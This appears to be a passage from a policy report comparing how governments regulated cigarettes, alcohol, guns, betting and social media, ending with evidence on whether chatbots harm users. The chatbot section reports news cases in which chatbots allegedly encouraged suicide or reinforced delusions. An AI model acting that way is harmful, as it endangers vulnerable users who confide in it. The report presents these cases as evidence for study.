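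Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under it, a website does not count as the publisher of what other people post, and it keeps that protection if it removes offensive material. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that America Online was protected even after a man had complained repeatedly about false posts that were bringing him death threats. Most other courts followed that reading. The same year the Supreme Court struck down the Act's main limits on indecent material but left Section 230 in place. Social media companies therefore had legal protection from the start, whereas gun makers had to lobby for theirs after cities sued them.

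The First Amendment limited states' power to restrict what minors could see. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, 7 to 2. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, relied on that ruling to challenge state social media laws. Judges blocked such laws in Arkansas and California in 2023 and in Ohio in 2024. In Congress, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

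The main federal law protecting children online, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, covers only those under 13. It requires a website to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data, but a site for general audiences has to comply only if it actually knows that a user is under 13. The easiest way to avoid this requirement was to officially ban children under 13, ask users for their date of birth and never check it.

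Users also liked the products, which were free, so there was no obvious sale to tax and no bill to complain about. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed on it. Yet the same students would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many users were apparently there because their friends were, which makes them weaker defenders of the product than gun owners are of guns. States also collected no special tax from social media, so their budgets didn't benefit from it as they did from cigarettes and betting.

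### Does social media harm teenagers?

American teenagers' mental health got worse as smartphones spread. In federal surveys, the share of high school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, then fell to 53% in 2023. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise social media caused.

The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the link is very weak. In 2019 they analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Wearing glasses was more strongly linked to low well-being than using digital technology was.

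Jonathan Haidt, whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* influenced many legislators, and Jean Twenge reply that this figure mixes boys with girls and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at 0.15 to 0.20, which is 2 to 4% of the variation. A correlation that small can still go with large gaps between light and heavy users. In a 2018 study of nearly 11,000 British 14-year-olds, Yvonne Kelly and colleagues found that girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media scored 50% higher for depression than girls who spent one to three hours. For boys the gap was 35%.

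Correlations can't show whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones. Facebook's early history offers better evidence, because the site opened at American colleges at different times. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used those staggered dates and found in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. That would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd on that index. But the students were older than the teenagers in the current lawsuits, and Facebook was a much simpler product then.

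Experiments that pay people to quit give similar numbers. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in 2020 that adults who left Facebook for four weeks reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found almost the same average, 0.088, but he could not distinguish it from zero and concluded that the experiments did not show harm. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object that Ferguson combined studies lasting weeks with studies lasting a day, in which people may feel worse because they miss their phones.

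The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about how to interpret them. The average effect is probably real but small. An average can hide serious harm to a few people, as it did with sports betting, and an experiment in which one person quits can't measure what would happen if a whole school did. But the evidence is far weaker than it was for smoking, which raised the risk of lung cancer roughly tenfold. In 2023 the Surgeon General could cite only a correlation, that teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. Around the same time, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

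### Suing over design

Public opinion changed faster than the scientific evidence did. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal Meta research, leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, showing that the company knew Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. As with tobacco, the leak shifted the argument from whether the product was harmful to what the company had known. State attorneys general from both parties opened an investigation.

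Plaintiffs still had to get past Section 230, and a lawsuit over a car crash had shown a way. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and their parents argued that it encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead because the claim was about a feature Snap had built and didn't depend on anything a user had posted.

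Lawyers for teenagers then made the same argument about infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Judges found it hard to separate design from content. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge handling the federal cases, ruled on the features one by one. She allowed claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but ruled that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, since a feed consists of other people's posts. In Los Angeles, the state judge Carolyn Kuhl decided that social media was not a "product" under product liability law. She let the plaintiffs sue for negligence instead, which required them to prove that the companies had been careless.

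The states had a second route, because Section 230 doesn't cover what a company says about itself. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Meta's alleged public campaign of deception about the risks fell easily within state consumer protection laws (order reproduced by FindLaw). In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts also ruled that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta, according to the advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026).

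### Two verdicts in two days

The first case to reach a jury was that of K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the trial, which lasted more than a month. Her lawyers showed the jury an internal memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to rival apps, although the minimum age was 13. Meta and Google pointed out that her medical records described abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. They also insisted there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness.

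The jury had to decide whether the design of the apps was a "substantial factor" in one woman's troubles, which did not require resolving that scientific dispute. On 25 March 2026 it found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment. Meta's share was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. The jurors were not unanimous, but a California civil verdict needs only nine of twelve votes. The trial judge refused to overturn the result, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

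No other teenager's case has produced a verdict. The next two plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial began in late October, but Meta settled on the third day and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Thousands of suits remain. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the big technology companies, expects the next school district trial in January 2027. One $6 million verdict, under appeal, is weak evidence of how other juries would decide, but the companies' willingness to settle suggests that they want to avoid more verdicts.

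The other verdict came a day before K.G.M.'s, in New Mexico, where the state had sued Meta for misleading the public about how well it protected children from sexual predators. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, and penalties of $5,000 each came to $375 million.

In August the judge added $567 million to treat and prevent harm to young people's mental health. He compared Meta's platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), a comparison that fits the state's argument that the platforms were a public nuisance. His order also capped under-18 accounts at 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. He declined to make Meta change its algorithms because of Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to the local site The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).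 Those protections still limited what the state could get even after it had won. Meta plans to appeal.

In a third New Mexico ruling, in October 2026, another judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, this time for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta is appealing that too.

### The Meta settlement

On 18 August 2026 Meta went on trial in Oakland, California, against four of the 29 states that had sued it together in federal court. Meta had warned in a filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify. Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three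 territories without admitting wrongdoing.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on 26 August, the day the parties submitted it, and her judgment took effect the next day. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* describes her approval as covering the 29 states in the federal case. Each of the other states gets its first payment only after a court enters a separate judgment for that state.

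The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. Meta must limit them to two hours a day by default, block the apps overnight, silence notifications during school hours, hide like counts and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also offer a feed without personalized recommendations. Only a parent can lift the time limits. An independent auditor will check compliance.

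Some of these limits would tighten if Meta's rivals agreed to similar ones:

| Term | Agreed now | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Meta's apps | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of time limits | 5 years | 10 years |
| Payment over ten years | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.2 billion, if the richest rivals also pay |

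PPC Land points out that messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count toward the two-hour limit. The rules on age assurance are stricter. If Meta hasn't assessed a user's age within 14 days of their joining, it must treat them as a teenager. Within a year, any commercial age check it uses may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds, and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, for adults. Most of the changes are due by late February 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect.

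The payment is small for Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025. Even the full $17.2 billion is less than 9% of one year's sales, and spread over ten years it is under 1% a year. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group that considers the deal too weak, calculates that each year's payment equals about ten days of profit. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco settlements, which cost the cigarette companies about $8 billion a year. But the Meta deal is better than the tobacco deal in one way, because the payments don't rise when teenagers use Instagram more, so the states have no financial reason to keep them scrolling.

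Lawsuits by private plaintiffs and school districts continue. Texas made a separate agreement, which brings the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Florida and New Mexico stayed out. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the national deal was weaker than his own court order, which bans romantic or sexualized AI chatbot conversations with minors. The national settlement also excludes chatbots from the future rivals that would have to match its limits.

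### Australia's age limit

Australia set an age limit instead. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. A company that systematically fails to do so risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), but children and parents face no penalty.

Most children have got round Australia's ban so far. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the first results from the regulator's long-term study. The share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. But the share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most 10- to 15-year-olds used social media as often as before, and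 that their parents knew less about it.

University of Newcastle researchers reached similar results with a smaller group of 408 adolescents, surveyed before the law and three months after it. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of them had met an age check, but most of the checks only asked for an age or a photo. Between 15% and 19% got around the ban with a fake account, and others borrowed an account from a friend or relative. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but not among 12- and 13-year-olds.

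These results cover the first three months, when enforcement had hardly begun. The regulator blames the platforms' weak age checks and is investigating five of them, and the government plans to double the maximum fine. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government defends the law by comparing it to the minimum drinking age. The comparison is reasonable, because drinking ages save lives even though many teenagers drink. But a shop assistant can ask for identification, and the platforms in Australia mostly haven't asked for it. Neither study can yet show whether the law has improved anyone's mental health.

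Some people feared that children shut out of social media would turn to chatbots. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that the regulator found no statistically significant change in children's use of chatbots. This is weak reassurance, because few children were shut out.

Other governments did not wait for the results. By June 2026 Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had all moved toward similar laws.

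American states have mostly regulated features, which raises fewer constitutional problems than keeping children off a platform. A 2024 California law restricts addictive feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and a federal appeals court upheld most of it in 2025. California passed another law on addictive features, AB 1709, in 2026. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge ruled against Meta and TikTok, finding that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. If higher courts agree, the companies will lose much of the First Amendment defense that worked in Arkansas and Ohio. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a feed counts as speech when an algorithm chooses posts based only on a user's past behavior.

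## Which factors decide how a harmful product is treated?

American social media companies went from having almost no rules to paying a $17 billion settlement in about ten years, while the evidence that their products harm teenagers changed much less. Scientists had good evidence against cigarettes in 1950, but Congress did little about it for decades. Evidence of harm therefore can't be the main factor in how strictly a government treats a product, and economists and political scientists have looked for better explanations.

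### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson started by asking who loses and who gains from a policy. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test "capture" theory, which holds that industries end up controlling their regulators. He thought the theory was misguided, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*.

Wilson's theory sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives an example of each type. When a few people bear the costs and a few benefit, as in telecommunications, organized groups fight each other. When many people each bear a small cost and a few benefit a lot, as with spending on rivers and harbors, the few usually get their way. Wilson called this client politics. When both costs and benefits are spread widely,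 as with welfare increases, majority opinion matters most.

Rules on harmful products mostly belong to the remaining type, in which the costs fall on a few companies and everyone else gains only a little. Clean air rules, which Melnick describes in these terms, are the standard example. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such rules rarely pass unless somebody rouses the public. Candace Lightner did this in campaigning against drunk driving.

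The 2005 gun law looks like client politics. Gun makers and dealers gained a lot from it, while the people it hurt were future shooting victims, who did not yet know they would be shot. But Wilson's scheme doesn't explain why some campaigners win and others lose. Congress pushed the states to adopt a drinking age of 21 four years after Lightner founded her group, while gun control campaigners have achieved much less in decades of work.

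### Industries that want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, help in fixing prices, limits on new competitors, or rules that hold back substitutes. Stigler thought any industry with enough political power would try to keep newcomers out. For example, the federal board that licensed airlines had not approved a new major carrier since 1938.

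Stigler's most careful test concerned the weight limits that every state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Stigler found that limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks competed less with trains because the average rail journey was longer. These factors accounted for about half of the differences between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

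Stigler argued that regulation usually benefits the industry it applies to, but he admitted exceptions, such as the special taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Alcohol and gambling are two of the five products compared here, so his theory is a poor guide to whether a government will get tougher on them. It is more useful for explaining the details of a regulation. For example, Altria's support for the 2009 tobacco law makes sense if the law also held back its newer rivals.

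Bruce Yandle, a former Federal Trade Commission economist, tried to explain in *Bootleggers and Baptists* why harsh rules can suit an industry too. When he went to Washington in 1976, some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they can sell more that day.

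Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) went further, arguing that social regulation lasts only if it has both kinds of support. In 1977, for example, Congress required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned cleaner coal. This pleased both environmentalists and producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, whose western rivals lost much of their advantage. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist who had worked in government, adds that the moral arguments that succeed can vary dramatically between administrations.

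The rule that beer must pass through a wholesaler fits Yandle's theory well, because temperance advocates supported it in 1933 and rich wholesalers support it today. Two other cases count against the theory. National Prohibition had both Baptists who supported it and bootleggers who profited from it, yet it lasted less than fourteen years. Australia's gun laws have lasted thirty years, although it is hard to name anyone who makes money from them.

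### Villains, victims and courts

Kersh and Morone studied how private habits such as smoking and overeating become political issues. In their account, doctors raise an alarm and officials worry about the cost of treatment, while the industry replies that people are free to choose. Campaigners then need someone to blame, either the users or the companies, and stories of greedy companies harming children work best. Congress usually can't agree on what to do, so the fight moves to the courts.

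One view is that lawsuits are likely when many people have suffered harm, the company is easy to identify, the public wants action and legislators are deadlocked. Party politics also helped the lawsuits against tobacco companies. Republicans controlled Congress and 33 governorships at the height of the fight, but Democrats were attorneys general in 30 states.

Kersh and Morone expected obesity to follow the same path, but so far it mostly hasn't. Teenagers who sued McDonald's in 2003 never got a jury trial. By early 2005, before such suits had achieved much, fourteen states had barred them. Klein (2010) found that companies still presented obesity as a matter of personal responsibility, much as tobacco companies had presented smoking. Social media fits the theory far better, because documents leaked, children were harmed, Congress deadlocked and 47 states joined one settlement.

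Nathanson (1999), in *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, compared the campaigns against smoking and guns to explain why the antismoking campaign had done better. A movement for non-smokers' rights began in 1971 and described its members as involuntary victims of other people's smoke. The tobacco companies tried to set up a movement for smokers' rights, but its groups were obvious fronts for the industry and nobody took them seriously. Gun owners had a real movement, which was already arguing in terms of rights. A 1993 issue of a National Rifle Association hunting magazine referred 34 times to the Second Amendment or the right to own guns.

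### Twelve decisions compared

These theories point to four factors that might decide whether a government tightens its rules. Each one becomes a yes-or-no question about a particular product at a particular time:

- **Traceable harm.** Could people at the time link a typical injury to the product without serious scientific dispute? A bullet wound and a gambling loss are easy to trace, but a teenager's depression is not.
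- **Unwilling victims.** Did the case for rules rest mainly on people who seemed not to have chosen the risk, chiefly children and bystanders?
- **Organized defenders.** Were users, firms or treasuries in a position to resist?
- **Legal shield.** Did one block the main route that opponents were using?

The last column records whether sellers ended up with stricter limits on balance.

| Case | Traceable harm | Unwilling victims | Organized defenders | Legal shield | Rules tightened |
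|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cigarettes, 1970 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| US cigarettes, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US alcohol, 1920 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US alcohol, 1933 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| US alcohol, 1984 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US guns, after 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australian guns, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US sports betting, after 2018 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
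| Indian money games, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US social media, 2015 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| US social media, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Australian social media, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No scholar has published this table. Its answers are this report's own judgments, made after the outcome of each case was known.

Alcohol had no organized defenders in 1920 because the brewers and distillers had fallen out and the income tax had replaced liquor revenue. It had none in 1984 because the new drinking age affected people under 21, who had little political organization. Cigarettes had legal protection in 1970 because Congress had overridden stricter warnings. Bailey notes that virtually all federal consumer safety laws exempt tobacco. In 1998 the labeling laws still blocked some smokers' claims but did not stop the states from suing over medical costs.

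The "no" in the last column for cigarettes in 1970 is the most debatable answer. The broadcast advertising ban was a real limit, but the same law also limited states' power to regulate cigarette advertising, so the industry was arguably no worse off.

### Reducing the table to a rule

The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis in 1987 to compare sets of cases too small for ordinary statistics. Researchers using it describe each case as a combination of conditions and look for the shortest rule that fits the outcomes.

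Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations of answers. The twelve cases cover only seven of them:

| Traceable harm, victims, defenders, shield | Cases | Rules tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, no | US cigarettes 1998, Australian guns, Indian money games | Yes |
| Yes, yes, no, no | US alcohol 1920 and 1984 | Yes |
| No, yes, yes, no | US social media 2026, Australian social media | Yes |
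| Yes, no, yes, no | US alcohol 1933, US sports betting | No |
| Yes, no, yes, yes | US cigarettes 1970 | No |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | US guns | No |
| No, no, yes, yes | US social media 2015 | No |

Before simplifying the table, an analyst checks for contradictions, which are cases with identical answers but different outcomes. This table has none. Marx and Dusa (2011), in *Crisp-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis (csQCA), Contradictions and Consistency Benchmarks for Model Specification*, examined the assumption that a badly chosen set of factors will produce contradictions. The check is somewhat informative for these twelve cases, because assigning the outcomes by coin toss would have had a 1 in 32 chance of producing no contradictions.

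The reduction then works by comparing combinations that led to the same outcome and differ in one answer:

1. Cigarettes in 1998 and alcohol in 1920 differ only in whether the product had organized defenders. Rules tightened both times, so that answer drops out, leaving "traceable harm, unwilling victims and no shield".
2. Cigarettes in 1998 and Australian social media differ only in whether the harm was traceable. Rules tightened both times, which leaves "unwilling victims, organized defenders and no shield".
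3. Putting these together gives "unwilling victims and no shield, plus either traceable harm or organized defenders".

The last part of that rule is odd, since nobody thinks that organized defenders help to bring about stricter limits. It remains only because no case combines unwilling victims with disputed harm, no defenders and no legal shield. Australia tightened its rules on social media even though some of the world's richest companies defended it, and a government would presumably find it easier to act against a product that nobody defended. If we assume that the missing case would also lead to stricter limits, the rule shortens to "unwilling victims and no legal shield".

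The list of factors can't be any shorter, because products that differ on just one of them have been treated differently. On these factors, American sports betting differs from Australian guns only in who the victims are, yet Australia tightened its gun laws and the United States loosened its betting rules. American guns differ from Australian guns only in their legal shield, and the United States did not tighten its gun rules.

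Only three of the twelve cases show that the rule needs both conditions. Without American guns, "unwilling victims" alone would fit all eleven remaining cases. Without alcohol in 1933 and American sports betting, "no legal shield" alone would fit the other ten.

### Changing the doubtful answers

The table's answer for alcohol in 1933 is the easiest to dispute. Drinkers still had wives and children who had not chosen to live with a drunk, just as they had in 1920. The answer is "no" because the debate had shifted to jobs, taxes and crime. Some campaigners for repeal, such as Pauline Sabin's women's organization, argued that Prohibition was the real danger to children. If the answer were "yes", alcohol in 1933 would have the same answers as cigarettes in 1998, Australian guns and Indian money games but the opposite outcome, so no rule built from these four factors could fit all the cases.

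India is a doubtful case. The table follows the government in treating the players and their families as unwilling victims, but most players were adults who chose to pay. If that answer is changed to "no", India matches American sports betting in the table, even though India closed the industry while the United States was opening it up.

Indian courts had also protected games of skill for years, which could reasonably count as a legal shield. India would then match American guns on these factors but have tighter rules. Either change would leave the rule reliable where it predicts stricter limits, but would show that a government can impose them even when the rule's conditions aren't met.

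American social media in 2026 is a worse problem for the rule. The table lists it as having no shield, although Section 230 and the First Amendment were still in force, because claims about design and deception got around them. But concluding that there was no shield because the lawsuits succeeded would make the rule true by definition. If social media is counted as shielded, the rule fails in the case that most resembles chatbots.

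The rule is still right in 11 of 12 cases after any one of these changes, or if the 1970 cigarette law is counted as a tightening. If all of them are made at once, it is right in 8 of 12, the same score as guessing "tightened" every time.

Fast food is a useful extra test of the rule because the rule wasn't based on it. By 2005 campaigners were talking about overweight children, and most states had no law barring obesity lawsuits. Under those conditions the rule predicts stricter limits, but Congress had passed nothing significant by then. In 2010 Congress required calorie counts on chain restaurants' menus and better school meals. The rule may have been wrong about fast food or only early, and it can't settle which because it doesn't predict when limits will come.

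Critics have made similar complaints about published studies that use this method. Simon Hug showed with simulations that small errors in the answers can change the results, and Bear Braumoeller showed that even convincing findings can be due to chance. Twelve cases also can't prove a cause. All of them are famous fights, which leaves out products that hardly anyone wanted to restrict, and they influenced one another, as the tobacco and gun lawsuits did. The rule is best treated as a reasonable first guess about a new product.

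### Deaths and strictness

The number of people a product kills is a poor guide to how strictly governments treat it:

| Cause | Estimated deaths a year | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, US, 1990s | 419,000 | Adults could still buy cigarettes |
| Obesity, US, early 2000s | Nearly 300,000 | Fourteen states barred lawsuits |
| Alcohol, US, 2020s | 178,000 | The general federal beer tax stayed at its 1991 rate |
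| Guns, US, 2023 | 46,728 | Federal law still blocked most suits against makers |
| Second-hand smoke, US, early 1990s | 3,000, lung cancer only | States banned smoking in workplaces and bars |
| Guns, Australia, mid-1990s | About 500 | Governments banned many types of gun |

The smoking figure is an estimate reported by Reason (1998). For obesity, Kersh and Morone (2002) gave 280,000 deaths a year in *How the Personal Becomes Political* and nearly 300,000 in a later article. Both obesity figures were probably too high, because researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention soon reduced the estimate to about 112,000, which is still more than twice the number of gun deaths.

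If anything, the deadlier products in this table face looser rules. India banned money games and Australia barred under-16s from social media accounts without a reliable count of deaths from either. Cigarette deaths also can't explain why Congress protected the industry in 1970 but the states sued it in the 1990s.

A product that kills hundreds of thousands of people usually has tens of millions of users, who make it harder to restrict. The risk to each user is a better guide to how strictly a product is regulated than the total number of deaths. Cigarettes kill a far larger share of smokers than alcohol does of drinkers, and the rules on cigarettes are stricter. But the risk to each user can't explain why gun laws are stricter in Australia than in the United States.

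Nathanson concluded, partly from the early campaign against second-hand smoke, that a health campaign's success may have little to do with the scientific importance of its message. A campaign's choice of victims to emphasize can also mislead people about who is most at risk. Campaigners against guns talk mostly about children, although the people most likely to die are young black men in inner cities and people who kill themselves.

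### What the table leaves out

Organized defenders dropped out of the rule for two reasons. Ten of the twelve cases have them, so their presence does little to distinguish one case from another. Successful defenders also often win by getting a legal shield, so their influence is already counted in the shield column. Gun owners and gun makers got one in 2005, and cigarette companies did much the same in 1965.

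Tax revenue should be considered as a separate factor. The desire for it helped end Prohibition and spread betting from state to state. But India gave up its gaming taxes, so revenue seems to matter most when a neighboring government can collect it instead.

The table also leaves out substitutes. A smoker who can't light up in a bar can step outside, which makes that rule fairly easy to accept. A drinker in 1920 could buy from a bootlegger, which undermined the ban. Governments don't always favor the safer substitute. Brad Rodu estimated, as Reason reported, that if all 46 million American smokers switched to smokeless tobacco, at worst 6,000 a year would die of oral cancer, but many health campaigners still opposed recommending it.

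A law can also count as a tightening without changing much. Prohibition, India's ban and Australia's age limit are all counted as "yes", as is the end of smoking on planes, which nearly everyone obeys. Yandle pointed out that regulators try to limit their own burdens, including enforcement and the consequences of mistakes, and therefore like simple rules that apply to everybody. That may help explain why governments so often choose age limits, which are easy to write but very hard to enforce online.

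Slow changes in what people find acceptable may matter more than any of these factors. Kersh and Morone suggest that these campaigns mainly affect how citizens choose to live. In a 1981 study, the economist Kenneth Warner found that American smoking fell during the 1970s even after he accounted for taxes and news coverage, and he attributed the fall to a growing non-smoking ethos. That ethos probably also helped to pass the laws.

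This complicates the rule, because a campaign against a product partly determines who is seen as an unwilling victim. In 1970 a non-smoker on a plane was a passenger who disliked the smell, but by 1990 Congress was protecting non-smokers from other people's smoke. Laws alone don't reliably create the norm that non-smokers should be protected. France restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places in 1976 and again in 1990, yet at the end of the 1990s Nathanson still saw relatively little change in the French culture of smoking.

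## How strong is the evidence that chatbots harm their users?

Of the four factors, the hardest to settle for chatbots is whether anyone can trace the harm to the product. Some people have died after confiding in a chatbot. In several trials, researchers mostly found small average effects on loneliness, some good and some bad. But nobody has shown whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, and the trials so far are much too small to find out.

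### Deaths and crises

Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide after months of anxiety and depression. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) lists other cases from the news. A Character.AI chatbot allegedly played a key part in a 14-year-old boy's suicide, and one on the app Chai reportedly encouraged a man to end his life. In other cases, ChatGPT reportedly reinforced delusions that ended in suicide and murder.

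These cases are stronger evidence than most anecdotes because chatbots leave transcripts. Investigators can read what the chatbot wrote, and some of it was plainly dangerous. But a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. If ChatGPT hadn't been there, Rottenberg might have told a friend, or she might have told nobody.

The cases in the news are also a lopsided sample, because reporters cover deaths but rarely hear about people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that chatbots may sometimes help prevent suicide. Several families are suing over deaths, and as in the social media trial, a jury can reach a verdict without settling the wider scientific question.

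### A million conversations about suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The technology news site The Decoder put that at 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

Whether OpenAI's figure is high depends on how many people are suicidal anyway. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and addiction services, surveyed more than 60,000 people and estimated that 1.8% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. That is twelve times OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI counted people over a week and SAMHSA over a year, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT users are at lower risk.

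To compare the two, we need to know how long people stay in that state. Suppose that everyone who makes a plan is at risk for only one week of the year. Then about 0.035% of adults (1.8% divided by 52) would be at risk in any given week, and the ChatGPT rate would be more than four times as high. If they were at risk all year, the ChatGPT rate would be a twelfth of the general one. The rates match if the danger lasts a little over four weeks:

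| Americans aged | Made a suicide plan in the past year | Weeks at risk that would match ChatGPT's 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and over | 1.8% | 4.3 |
| 18 to 25 | About 4% | 2.0 |
| 12 to 17 | 5.1% | 1.5 |

The figure for young adults comes from The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health*. If ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population, the lower rows are the fairer comparison, and they make its rate look less unusual.

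The OpenAI and SAMHSA figures also differ in other ways. OpenAI can't count suicidal users who never mention suicide to ChatGPT. It also counts some people who aren't suicidal, because it accepts false alarms to catch more real cases. ChatGPT has users all over the world, while SAMHSA surveys only Americans.

Even a perfect comparison of how often ChatGPT users and other people are suicidal wouldn't show whether ChatGPT caused the difference. If the rate were higher among users, the reason might be that distressed people look for someone to talk to. People who call crisis lines are also suicidal far more often than average, but that isn't evidence that the lines harm them. If the rate were lower, users might have been healthier or better off to begin with, and ChatGPT could still be making some of them worse.

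The estimate does show how much the chatbot's answers matter. If ChatGPT responded badly to just 1% of those users, that would affect 12,000 people a week. OpenAI doesn't publish an error rate for ordinary conversations. On a set of especially difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it found that its October 2025 model met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

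### What users report

Surveys can show how many people rely on chatbots. In the Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, about a third had at some point discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. The survey also found that 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support, a figure quoted in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

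Rauh and colleagues report that 52% of the teenagers in the same survey used companions regularly and 33% used them for social purposes, such as friendship, romance or practicing conversation. Those figures include teenagers who used general assistants as companions.

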